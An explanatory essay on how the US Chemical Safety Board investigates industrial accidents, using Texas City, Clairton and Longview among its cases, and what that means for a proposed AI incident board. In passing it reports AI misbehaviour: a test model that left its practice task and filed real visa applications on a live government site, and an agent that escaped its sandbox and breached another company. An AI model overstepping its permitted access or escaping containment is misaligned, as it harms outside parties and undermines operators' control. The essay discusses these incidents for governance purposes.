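# What an Accident Investigator Without Enforcement Power Can Achieve: The US Chemical Safety Board and the Case for an AI Incident Board

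## What is an investigator without enforcement power, and why consider one for AI?

An accident investigator without enforcement power is a public body that works out why an accident happened and recommends changes, but has no legal authority to impose them through fines, orders, licences or binding rules. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (the Chemical Safety Board, or CSB) is one such body, and has investigated explosions, fires and toxic releases at American industrial sites since 1998. In 2026, after AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers, some experts and members of Congress argued that AI needs an investigator too. The CSB's record is useful evidence of what an AI investigator could do without enforcement power.

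Several public bodies may respond to a serious accident. A regulator sets rules for an industry, inspects for compliance and punishes breaches. A prosecutor brings charges, and a court decides who is guilty of a crime or who must pay for the damage. An investigator explains what happened. All of them may want the same documents and witnesses, but an inspector can close the file after finding which rule the company broke, and a court can stop after finding who was at fault. Neither has to explain an accident in which everyone obeyed the law, though such an accident may well mean that the law has a gap. The CSB gives this as a reason for its design. It says Congress made it nonregulatory and independent so that it could inform industry and protect the public whether or not a chemical release broke an existing rule.

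An investigator separate from the regulator is also free to criticise the regulator. A weak rule or a missed inspection may be among the causes of a disaster, and the agency responsible is badly placed to say so. For chemical plants, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces workplace safety rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does the same for pollution and other environmental threats. An explosion can concern both agencies, since it may kill operators on the site and send toxic gas over a nearby town. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) points out that OSHA's 1992 Process Safety Management rule mainly protected workers, not nearby communities.

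Congress kept the CSB's investigations separate from the rulemaking, inspection and enforcement work of both regulators, and the CSB says that no other agency or executive branch official may direct its activities. The CSB can still advise the regulators. In May 2026, for example, it sent the EPA written comments on a rule the EPA had proposed.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 but did not fund it until 1998, and the board began work that January. The Senate's record of the bill described the board's principal role as investigating accidents to "identify the cause or causes so that similar events might be prevented". The model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an older federal body that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Both boards make recommendations and leave regulation to others.

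The CSB's remit covers any accidental chemical release that kills someone, causes serious injury or does substantial property damage. Congress also told it to investigate some releases that did less harm but could have killed or injured a number of people among the general public. The President appoints the five board members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. Staff investigators, including chemical and mechanical engineers and industrial safety specialists, do the fieldwork, but a report becomes final only when the board votes for it. Three of the five seats were empty in May 2026, according to *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), an annual review by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, which also oversees the CSB.

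The CSB is tiny by federal standards. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 42 full-time professional staff and a budget of $14.4 million for the year to September 2025, and identifies uncertainty about future funding as one of the agency's main problems. By the end of that fiscal year, its teams had deployed to more than 180 incidents, an average of six or seven a year. Those incidents killed over 220 people and injured more than 1,300.

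Far more accidents happen than the CSB can visit. Companies have had to report serious chemical releases to it since 2020, and by mid-April 2025 it had data on 495 of them, or roughly a hundred a year. The CSB could not do much good by fixing one plant at a time, even if every plant it visited followed its advice. It has to rely on safety recommendations, each of which asks a named organisation to take a specific action. It had issued 1,025 of these by the end of September 2025. The recipient may be the company that had the accident, a regulator, a trade union or a standards body, which publishes technical practices for an industry to follow. A change to a standard can affect hundreds of plants that the CSB never visits.

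An investigator like the CSB costs little compared with the damage caused by the accidents it investigates. In about three years from July 2022, the CSB published 22 final reports covering 24 incidents that had caused more than $3 billion in damage. Its budgets for three years total about $43 million. An agency of this size would pay for itself if its reports prevented even a small fraction of such losses. The damage figure is not evidence that they do, because it counts losses that occurred before the CSB investigated.

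### Causes and blame

The CSB looks for the root causes of an accident, which are the underlying conditions in design, management or regulation whose removal would have prevented this accident or others like it. Suppose the brake cable on a hired bicycle snaps on a hill and the rider breaks a wrist. The snapped cable is the immediate cause, the last physical or technical failure before the harm. The root causes are that the hire shop has no schedule for checking cables and pays its mechanic by the number of bicycles returned to the rack each day. Replacing the cable makes that bicycle safe, but the root causes remain and the next cable will fray in the same way.

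The CSB's definition is close to this. Under it, root causes are usually deficiencies in safety management systems, but they can be any factor without which the accident would not have happened. Read literally, that includes the slope of the hill and the dry weather, since the rider would not have injured their wrist if the hill had been flat or if rain had postponed the trip. A root cause finding is therefore partly an engineering result and partly an argument about what to fix, because the investigator has to judge which of the many necessary conditions somebody could reasonably change, and two competent people may choose differently.

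A no-blame investigation looks for the causes of an accident to prevent a repeat, and does not decide guilt or liability. In the bicycle case, it would end with advice to the shop, and perhaps to the trade association that writes guidance for hire shops. It gives nobody immunity, so the rider can still sue and a regulator can still fine the shop. The argument for a separate inquiry is that people will speak more openly in it. A mechanic who expects to be fired or sued has good reason to blame the cable and keep quiet about the pay scheme.

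The same distinction applies to AI. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and filed it there. The department processed none of the applications. The immediate cause is clear, because the model took a wrong action. An investigator looking for root causes would want to know why a form-filling exercise had access to the live internet, and why submissions in May were followed by more in August.

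### What counts as an AI incident

People still disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and the definition determines which events are reported and investigated. Chemical investigators seldom have this problem, because it is usually clear whether an explosion took place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to include events in which nobody was harmed. In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) added another definition in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's term for advanced AI.

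| Definition | What it covers | Does it count if nobody is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (a public catalogue) | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Yes, if harm was near |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Similar harms, mostly with a higher bar for severity | No |
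| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Only in the deception case |
| US federal guidance, "SI control incident" | Significant actions by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls | Yes |

The visa applications fit the federal definition of an incident well, but they would probably fall outside the European and Californian definitions because nobody died and nothing broke. The AI Incident Database uses "near miss" for an event that almost did harm, while the federal agencies use it for an event that almost became a control incident, regardless of harm. The visa episode was a full incident under the federal definition, because the model had already crossed the boundary its operator had set.

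An investigator benefits most from defining an AI incident broadly, as an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system caused harm or came close to doing so. Close calls offer the same lessons as disasters with less harm, and Congress included some of them in the CSB's remit for the same reason it included disasters, to prevent the next one. Including "use" means the definition also covers misuse. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the standards institute NIST, separates attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from harm that AI systems cause through malfunction or misuse. A theft alone is a security breach, but it becomes an AI incident under the broad definition if the thief uses the model to do damage, or nearly does.

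### Why an AI incident board, and does one exist?

An AI incident board would investigate AI incidents independently and without assigning blame, and it could recommend changes but not compel them. As of December 2026, no such board appears to exist in any US state, the US federal government or the European Union. The position elsewhere is less certain, since a government could give the work to an existing agency without setting up a new board. In Washington the idea is still a proposal. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a bipartisan bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts had called for a new federal investigative agency.

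What governments have built so far is reporting. The EU AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to notify the authorities of a serious incident, depending on the harm, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In October the White House's task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. In it NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to work with independent outside auditors and evaluators as well, but the practices are voluntary, and a developer can still choose to keep the analysis to its own staff. As late as November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work. (A developer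 trains a model; a deployer puts it to use.)

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the think tank GovAI, discusses the aftermath. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. GovAI credits a voluntary inquiry with concrete lessons, though the inquiry's limited scope left important questions open. An investigator modeled on the CSB could start work without first finding that a law was broken, which is the strongest reason to consider one for AI, where rules are few and new.

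Another reason is candour. Hoefer observes that a frank report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. There may also be a political reason. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI, and a body that can only make recommendations asks less of such a government than a regulator would.

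Explanations of what went wrong may not be what AI policy lacks. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats want to investigate AI companies and impose new rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Both complaints are about enforcement. The comparison with chemicals is also weak because the federal practices for AI incidents are voluntary. When the CSB finds a gap in the rules, it can ask OSHA or the EPA to close it, and either agency can then bind the whole industry. Even if an AI board succeeded in getting the voluntary practices tightened, companies would not have to follow them.

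Whether such a board would be worth having depends on whether it can find root causes, such as the conditions that led to a leaking seal or a wrong model action, and whether anyone changes their practice as a result, even though no one is required to. It could do either without the other.

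## How does the Chemical Safety Board get from an explosion to its root causes?

CSB investigators work backwards from the damage, first establishing what happened physically and then asking why the equipment, the work and the management were in a state that allowed it. The fullest example is the CSB's two-year investigation of the explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people, injured about 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

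### Collecting the evidence

Under a 2020 rule described in the CSB's *Strategic plan*, a plant's owner has eight hours to report a chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or does more than $1 million in damage. The CSB's chairperson decides whether to send a team. Investigators need to arrive quickly because rescuers move wreckage, rain washes away residues and the company wants to restart the plant. The reporting rule did not exist in 2005, but CSB investigators still reached Texas City the morning after the explosion there.

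The CSB's *Board Order 040* (2017) sets out the steps of an investigation. One investigator takes charge, and CSB lawyers help draft agreements with the company on controlling the site and preserving evidence. The team photographs the scene, takes chemical samples, collects damaged equipment and arranges tests. It interviews witnesses who agree to talk, and can use subpoenas if necessary. It also checks whether the company complied with the relevant laws and industry standards, and whether those rules had gaps. If the workers have a union, its representatives can join site visits, help plan the equipment tests and review drafts.

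At Texas City, investigators conducted 370 interviews and gathered more than 30,000 documents. BP provided interviews and documents voluntarily, according to the CSB. Investigators also collected the refinery's control-system data from the day of the explosion and from five years of earlier startups, and brought in outside specialists in blast damage, vapour clouds, instruments and human factors.

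Investigators often test equipment to rule out explanations. In August 2025, workers at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania, which bakes coal into coke for steelmaking, were washing a cast iron valve made in 1953 with pressurised water when it broke. Flammable gas escaped and exploded, killing two people. The CSB's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026) describes how investigators compared the broken valve with an intact one from the neighbouring row of ovens. Ultrasonic tests showed no significant thinning from corrosion, a magnetic test showed no sign of earlier cracks, and a laser scan showed no obvious difference in shape. The remaining explanation was the water, which was trapped once the crew had lowered the valve's two gates. Its pressure rose until the iron broke.

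The CSB never learned what that pressure was. The valve had no gauge, the basement had no camera and the pump truck supplied no data. The crew remembered running the truck's engine "at 3,000" in third gear, but the CSB did not convert this into a pressure. It therefore published a "likely" sequence of events, reconstructed from witness accounts, video shot outside the basement and the position of the gates in the wreckage. The valve had survived, so the CSB could still make a firm finding about it despite the patchy record.

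### What happened in the tower

At Texas City, operators were restarting a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The written procedure called for sending liquid to storage, but an operator had closed the valve on that line. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the 170-foot tower had reached 158 feet, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The level reading was falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

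The liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower to three pressure relief valves. Its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the valves, which opened for six minutes. They emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches emergency discharges, with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. An idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary office trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

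The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) contains a timeline of these events and a second, much longer one that begins in the 1950s, when the refinery installed the blowdown system. The longer one records audits, budgets, staff cuts and earlier leaks. Without it, the startup would look like a freak event. In the five years before the explosion, most startups of the tower had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and nobody had investigated them. An investigator therefore has to explain why overfilling had become normal, as well as why the crew overfilled the tower that morning.

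### Drawing the causal diagram

A timeline gives only the order of events, so to find their causes the CSB draws a diagram, usually a logic tree or an AcciMap.

To build a logic tree, the investigator writes the harm at the top of a page and asks which conditions were needed to produce it. Each answer goes in a box underneath, and the investigator asks the same question about each box. The deaths at Texas City required a flammable cloud, something to ignite it and people close by. The cloud required an overfilled tower and a drum that discharged into the open air. A box stays only if there is evidence that the condition existed and if the event above it would not have happened without that condition. For example, the CSB examined whether distraction had contributed to the operators' mistakes and concluded that it had not.

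Three branches of such a tree, simplified from the CSB's findings, look like this:

| | The overfilled tower | The open stack | The trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The level instruments gave no warning | The drum released liquid into the air | Contractors were working close to the unit |
| Why? | Managers allowed the startup despite reported faults | Nobody had connected the drum to a flare, which burns off waste gas safely | BP's policy treated short-term trailers as posing little or no danger |
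| Why was that? | The refinery let equipment run until it failed, and budgets were shrinking | Amoco, the previous owner, and then BP passed up several chances to fit one | Industry guidance set no minimum distance and let companies choose their own criteria |

An AcciMap holds much the same information but sorts it by who controls each condition. The bottom row shows physical events, and the rows above it cover, in ascending order, the people doing the job, site managers, the company's leadership, and regulators and standards bodies. Arrows run from each condition to whatever it helped to cause. Because empty rows are easy to see, an investigator can tell when nobody has yet looked at the company's leadership or its regulator.

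Neither diagram has a natural end, because investigators can always ask "why?" again. The board order requires a formal causal analysis and recommendations with "broad preventive impact", but it has no rule for when to stop the analysis. The detailed procedures are in an internal protocol that the CSB does not release. Judging by its reports, investigators tend to stop at a condition that could cause other accidents and that an identifiable organisation could change.

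### From the control room to the boardroom

The operators at Texas City were probably exhausted. They had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The board operator ran the unit from the control room, using a screen that showed the liquid leaving the unit but not the liquid going in. A staffing assessment had recommended a second board operator for every startup, but BP did not assign one that day. Operators had no simulator for practising startups, and the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

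These conditions lead back to decisions about money. In 1999 BP told the refinery to cut costs by 25 percent, and it set another 25 percent target for 2005, though much of the equipment was in disrepair. Thirteen days before the explosion, managers signed a work order that acknowledged the tower's level transmitter needed repair but put off the work until after the startup. The open stack has a similar history. OSHA cited a drum like it at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco dropped a $400 million plan to eliminate such stacks in 1993, and replaced this one with the same kind of equipment in 1997. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

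The refinery's personal injury rate, a third of the industry average, made all this look acceptable to BP's leaders. In July 2004 the site reported its best rate ever to a visiting BP chief executive. But that rate mostly counts slips, falls and similar accidents. It doesn't measure process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. A plant's pipes can corrode and its alarms can fail for years without causing an explosion or raising its injury rate.

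The injury rate was misleading, as the CSB says, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because BP had better information. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In February 2005, a month before the explosion, two BP vice-presidents with the authority to act attended a presentation on the refinery's deteriorating condition, its inadequate training and the effects of budget cuts.

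The CSB traced the root causes to high levels of the company. BP's board had not properly overseen safety culture and the prevention of major accidents. Senior executives had rewarded personal safety without giving process safety the same attention, and had not provided enough resources. The refinery's managers had discouraged staff from reporting bad news and had run the unit without a flare, automatic high-level controls or adequate instruments. The CSB listed poor maintenance, the trailer policy and the failure to clear people from the area before a startup separately, as contributing causes.

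### Drafting and voting

The team groups its findings under a few "safety issues", each of which leads to recommendations. The three in the Clairton report are procedures and hazard analysis, building siting, and the company's process safety management. Specialists in the CSB's recommendations office help draft the wording, and the draft goes to reviewers inside and outside the agency. If the staff cannot agree on a substantive point, the executive director sends the board a summary of the opposing views and a proposed resolution.

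The board then votes. It approved the Texas City report 5–0 at a public meeting in the city attended by more than 200 people (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"*, 2007). The investigation produced 26 recommendations to nine organisations (CSB, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*). The Clairton vote was 2–0, with three board seats empty (Messer, *Board Action Report*, 2026).

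### Publishing before the end

The CSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, so that a hazard isn't left in place for two years. It did so at Texas City after the refinery had two more serious accidents in the summer of 2005. A hydrogen fire in July and a release in August both led to orders for the community to shelter indoors. On 17 August, the CSB asked BP's board to commission an independent panel on safety management and culture at its North American refineries, with full access to records and employees.

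The CSB made the unusual request that BP pay for a second inquiry into itself, because the CSB's own evidence came mostly from one refinery and it suspected that the problem was corporate. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the panel. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had significant process safety problems at all five of its US refineries and relied too heavily on injury rates to measure safety. The panel made ten recommendations, but determining the root causes of the explosion was outside its scope.

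The CSB acted on the trailers without waiting for the panel. The danger of putting people in light trailers beside a unit full of flammable liquid was clear without a finished causal diagram. In October 2005 the CSB urged the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, to write new guidance on where to place trailers, and API agreed. Two days later CSB investigators presented their preliminary findings in public. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) listed the location of the trailers first.

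The CSB applied the same reasoning at Clairton. The two people who died were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the gas pipes, in buildings that could not withstand an explosion. After the accident, U.S. Steel rebuilt the piping in almost the same place and planned to move the control rooms about 100 feet away, without properly studying whether that was far enough. In December 2025, early in the investigation, the CSB (2025) issued two interim recommendations, that the company assess every building at the site that people might occupy and that it then reduce the dangers it found. The final report repeated both and added five more.

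The CSB has published a good deal about the Longview case without naming a cause. On 26 May 2026 a storage tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers and releasing about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot, caustic liquid that breaks wood chips down into pulp. OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) calls the accident one of the deadliest US workplace disasters in recent decades.

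Three months later, the CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026) set out the investigators' findings so far. In July 2025, ten months before the failure, an inspection contractor had measured parts of the tank's wall at less than the minimum safe thickness. It called the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it. The contractor found large areas still too thin in October and again in February. The company did not repair the wall, take the tank out of use or reduce the amount it held. Early on 26 May, a fault elsewhere in the mill stopped the flow out of the tank while liquid kept coming in. By about 6:22 a.m. the tank was roughly 90 percent full. It failed at about 7:09, when maintenance crews had gathered in nearby workshops for their morning meetings.

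In August, the CSB's investigators were still working out how the tank failed. The obvious explanation is that a thin wall gave way under a high load, though the CSB has not said so. If examination of the metal confirms this, the investigators will still have to find out why a company that had paid for three inspections kept filling the tank. The final report is due in spring 2027, according to Packaging Dive. Early publication lets other mills check their tanks now, but it may also lead readers to settle on a cause well before the CSB does.

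| | Texas City | Clairton | Longview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 23 March 2005 | 11 August 2025 | 26 May 2026 |
| First early recommendations | 17 August 2005 | 23 December 2025 | None in the August 2026 update |
| Board vote on final report | 20 March 2007 | 3 August 2026 | Report expected in spring 2027 |

### Does a root cause depend on where the investigator stops?

If an investigator can always ask "why?" again, a root cause may just be the point at which they got tired, ran out of money or found somebody to criticise. In reply, the CSB borrows an argument from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. That board complained that many investigators find the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it, then go no further. The company replaces the part, retrains or replaces the person, and wrongly believes that it has solved the problem.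 This is a good argument against stopping early, but it doesn't establish where an investigator should stop.

The CSB's reports give the objection some support. At Texas City it named the failings of directors, executives and managers as root causes. At Clairton it called the excess pressure in the valve "the cause", and listed the missing procedure and weak safety management as contributing to it. By the Texas City report's standard, that pressure would be only the immediate cause. The Texas City report also lists the trailer policy as a contributing cause rather than a root cause, although every death happened in or around the trailers. It lists OSHA as neither, although the CSB criticised OSHA's inspections at length and sent it recommendations.

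The depth of an inquiry also depends on the size of the disaster. The CSB says it looked into the role of BP's London management because of the significance of the Texas City explosion. If the same cloud had drifted away without igniting, the causes would have been the same, but probably no one would have traced them to London. The recommendations also don't cover every cause. The Clairton report mentions in its statement of cause that the valve was made of cast iron, a brittle material, and has an appendix on the dangers of using it with flammable gas. The CSB did not specifically ask U.S. Steel to stop using it this way in any of the report's seven recommendations, and the company replaced some of the damaged valves with new cast iron ones.

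But investigators have grounds for choosing where to stop tracing causes, because different stopping points lead to different predictions. In October 2004 BP's managers discussed three accidents at Texas City that year and blamed them on casual compliance with rules and workers' personal tolerance of risk. If they had been right, stricter discipline should have made the refinery safer. If the weakness was in BP's management, similar trouble should have appeared in other units and at other sites, and it did. Besides the two further accidents at Texas City, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup in December 2005 and caught fire. The Baker panel's findings at all five refineries also support the management explanation.

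This is still weaker than proof. A company can have a poor safety culture for years without killing anyone, and the CSB had no comparison group of similar refineries with better directors. The CSB also words its findings more cautiously the further they are from the physical event. It says that at Clairton, buildings at a safe distance would have prevented the deaths or made the injuries less severe, while better safety management "could have" prevented the accident or reduced its severity. In its 2025 look back at Texas City, it says that reviewing the safety effects of budget and staff cuts would have made the disaster "less likely". Correcting a cause further from the event might prevent more accidents, but it is harder to show that the correction would have prevented the accident under investigation.

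The best answer to that trade-off is to make recommendations at several levels, as the CSB did at Texas City. It asked the refinery to fit its towers with more than one level indicator, API and the steelworkers' union to develop limits on working hours, and BP to appoint a director with experience of refinery operations and process safety. Even a reader who doubts that a new director would have saved anyone can see the value of a second level indicator. The objection therefore applies more to the label "root cause" than to the advice. The CSB's list of root causes stops at BP's board. Asking "why?" again would have led to the company's investors and the oil market, where a safety recommendation can achieve little.

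## What powers and protections does a no-blame investigation need?

The CSB cannot punish a company for an accident, but it can force the company to help explain what happened. Congress gave the board strong powers to collect evidence but much weaker protection for the people who provide it. England's health safety investigator also has strong powers, but it gives witnesses almost complete confidentiality.

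### The power to find out

The board's powers come from a subsection of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), which the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority* reproduces. The board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas for testimony, documents and other evidence. It can order any business that makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a deadline. Investigators who present their credentials and a written notice can enter a property where a release has killed or seriously injured someone or done substantial damage. They can inspect records and equipment there and take samples. Workers and their representatives have the same right to take part as in an OSHA inspection.

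The law treats a CSB request for information from a plant's owner as if it came from the EPA, and either agency can enforce the request. A company can therefore face penalties for withholding information from the CSB, although the CSB cannot penalize it for the accident itself.

The board has a little more leverage over regulators than over companies. When it sends a recommendation about accidental releases to the EPA or the Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for OSHA, the recipient must reply in writing within 180 days and give reasons for any refusal. Companies have no such duty. Congress also exempted the board's reports from review by any federal agency or court, so a company that dislikes a report cannot delay it with appeals.

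### What the bar on damages suits covers

Congress also barred anyone from using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations about an accident in a suit for damages. An injured worker who sues cannot show the jury the CSB's list of the company's failings, and the company cannot use findings that clear it.

The bar applies to suits for damages, and the text does not mention criminal trials or cases in which a regulator seeks a penalty. It also covers only the board's conclusions, not the evidence behind them, so the worker's lawyer can still obtain the company's inspection records, question the same operators and hire an engineer who reaches the same view as the CSB.

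The law does little to protect the information that witnesses and companies give the board. It makes the board's records available to the EPA, the Secretary of Labor, Congress and the public. A company can ask the board to keep a record confidential if publication would seriously harm its competitive position. That exception does not cover data on what the plant released, and the board cannot use it to withhold anything from Congress. The exception is meant to protect trade secrets, and it does not protect an operator who admits to skipping a check.

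The CSB tries to keep its investigators out of other people's lawsuits. Its rule *Legal proceedings; employee testimony and records production* generally forbids staff to testify, even under subpoena, unless the board agrees. The agency has a few dozen professional staff and could otherwise lose a good deal of working time to court appearances.

### Four years to enforce a subpoena

If a company refuses to obey a CSB subpoena, the board may have to ask a court to enforce it. On 20 April 2010 a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. The CSB served five subpoenas on Transocean, the rig's owner, asking for written answers and documents, including the company's internal investigation. Transocean did not fully comply, so the US government asked a federal court to enforce them on the CSB's behalf.

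Transocean argued that the CSB had no authority over the accident. The board can investigate only releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean said that the rig was a vessel in constant motion because it used thrusters to hold its position over the well. The law also bars the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which" the NTSB is authorised to investigate, and Transocean argued that the comma meant all marine oil spills belonged to the NTSB. The government read the clause as excluding only those spills that the NTSB could investigate, and said that this was not one of them because the rig was drilling and not transporting anything.

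The district court ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013 (Moure-Eraso, 2014, *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to suspend that order during the appeal (ISHN, *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB*). In September 2014 it ruled for the CSB by two votes to one. The majority held that the whole drilling installation was stationary, because 5,000 feet of pipe connected the rig to the wellhead and the rig had stayed there for about two months (Reavley, 2014, *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*). It also accepted that the CSB was investigating the escape of gas and the explosion, not the oil spill that followed. Judge Jones dissented, rejecting the idea that a vessel could be a stationary source. She compared the rig to a swimmer treading water, who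 is always moving.

The CSB won, but more than four years after the blowout. Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority, the material is relevant, and the demand is not too broad or burdensome. The government's initial burden of proof is light, but Transocean mainly challenged the board's authority because the accident was at the edge of its remit. An AI incident board could expect similar disputes unless its founding law clearly defined an AI incident, which is difficult while people disagree about the definition.

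The case is weaker evidence about whether fear of blame leads companies to resist investigators. Transocean had grounds to fear blame, since it pleaded guilty in 2013 to a federal pollution offence over the spill, but it never gave that fear as its reason for resisting the CSB.

### Hearing about accidents in time

Subpoenas are little use to an investigator who does not know that an accident has happened. The 1990 law required the CSB to issue a rule making companies report accidents, but the board operated for 22 years without one. The board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020) recounts the delay. A federal inspector general urged the board to write the rule in 2004, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, did the same in 2008. The board asked for public comments in 2009, received 27 and did not propose a rule for another decade.

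Community groups and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents government environmental staff, sued the board, according to PEER's *Court Orders Disclosure of Chemical Accident Emissions* (2019). The CSB argued, as quoted in the trade magazine Safety+Health, that it was a small agency and had put investigations ahead of rulemaking. Judge Amit Mehta called its inaction "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation", according to Akin Gump's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall*, and gave the board 12 months to issue the rule.

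The board had been relying heavily on the news to learn of accidents. It checked 1,923 accidents from roughly the previous ten years and found matching reports to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, for only 13 percent. Even among those, the media had alerted the CSB first 61 percent of the time. One reason so few accidents had hotline reports is that some laws require a call only if a plant releases more than a set quantity of a chemical, even though a smaller release can kill people.

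The rule took effect on 23 March 2020. It covers deaths, injuries that require inpatient hospital care, and damage of at least $1 million. The CSB first proposed a four-hour reporting deadline, but settled on eight hours after many companies and trade groups objected that managers would still be dealing with the emergency. The report needs only basic facts, such as what happened and which chemicals escaped, and the company has 30 days to correct it. A company that has already called the hotline can instead send the CSB the reference number within 30 minutes, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2020).

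Investigators need to move quickly partly because a plant's control system may overwrite its readings every 24 to 48 hours, and those readings are often essential to finding the cause. An AI incident board would have the same problem with activity logs if developers deleted them on a schedule.

Companies do not have to report near misses. The CSB acknowledged that a large release of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid would go unreported if by luck it hurt nobody and did little damage. The 1990 law requires the CSB to investigate some close calls, but the CSB reads this requirement as applying only when the release has already caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage.

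Once an accident has met that test, the board can also ask about worse accidents that could have happened. In 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw heavy debris close to tanks containing hydrofluoric acid. The company argued that CSB subpoenas could cover only the causes of the explosion, and a district judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. An appeals court upheld the board's power to ask about potential future releases, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*. An AI board that could investigate only after actual harm would miss cases such as the visa applications, in which nobody was hurt.

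The EPA enforces the reporting rule, which was more than five years old when the agency settled its first case. In July 2025 the EPA's *First-Ever Accidental Release Rule Settlement Reached with Pacific Gas & Electric* (2025) announced that the utility had failed to report a 2023 gas release in San Jose that seriously injured an employee. The penalty was $45,273, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces 'first-ever enforcement action' on reporting rule*. That is small for a large utility, but it shows other companies that the rule is enforced.

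### What the reports have produced

Companies had filed 586 reports by December 2025, including 321 involving serious injuries and 90 involving deaths, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) counted 133 reportable events in 2025, up from 83 in 2021. The increase could mean more accidents or more companies obeying the rule, and the CSB's database is not enough to distinguish the two.

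From July 2022 the CSB published only a few details from each report: the plant's name and location, the date, and whether the accident had involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board to offer more details on serious chemical releases*. In January 2025 it began to publish short summaries with a probable cause. A fourth volume of summaries, released in February 2026, brought the total to 94 accidents, more than the CSB could have investigated itself. They occurred in 31 states, killed 16 people and caused more than $4.5 billion in damage (Chemical Safety Board, 2026).

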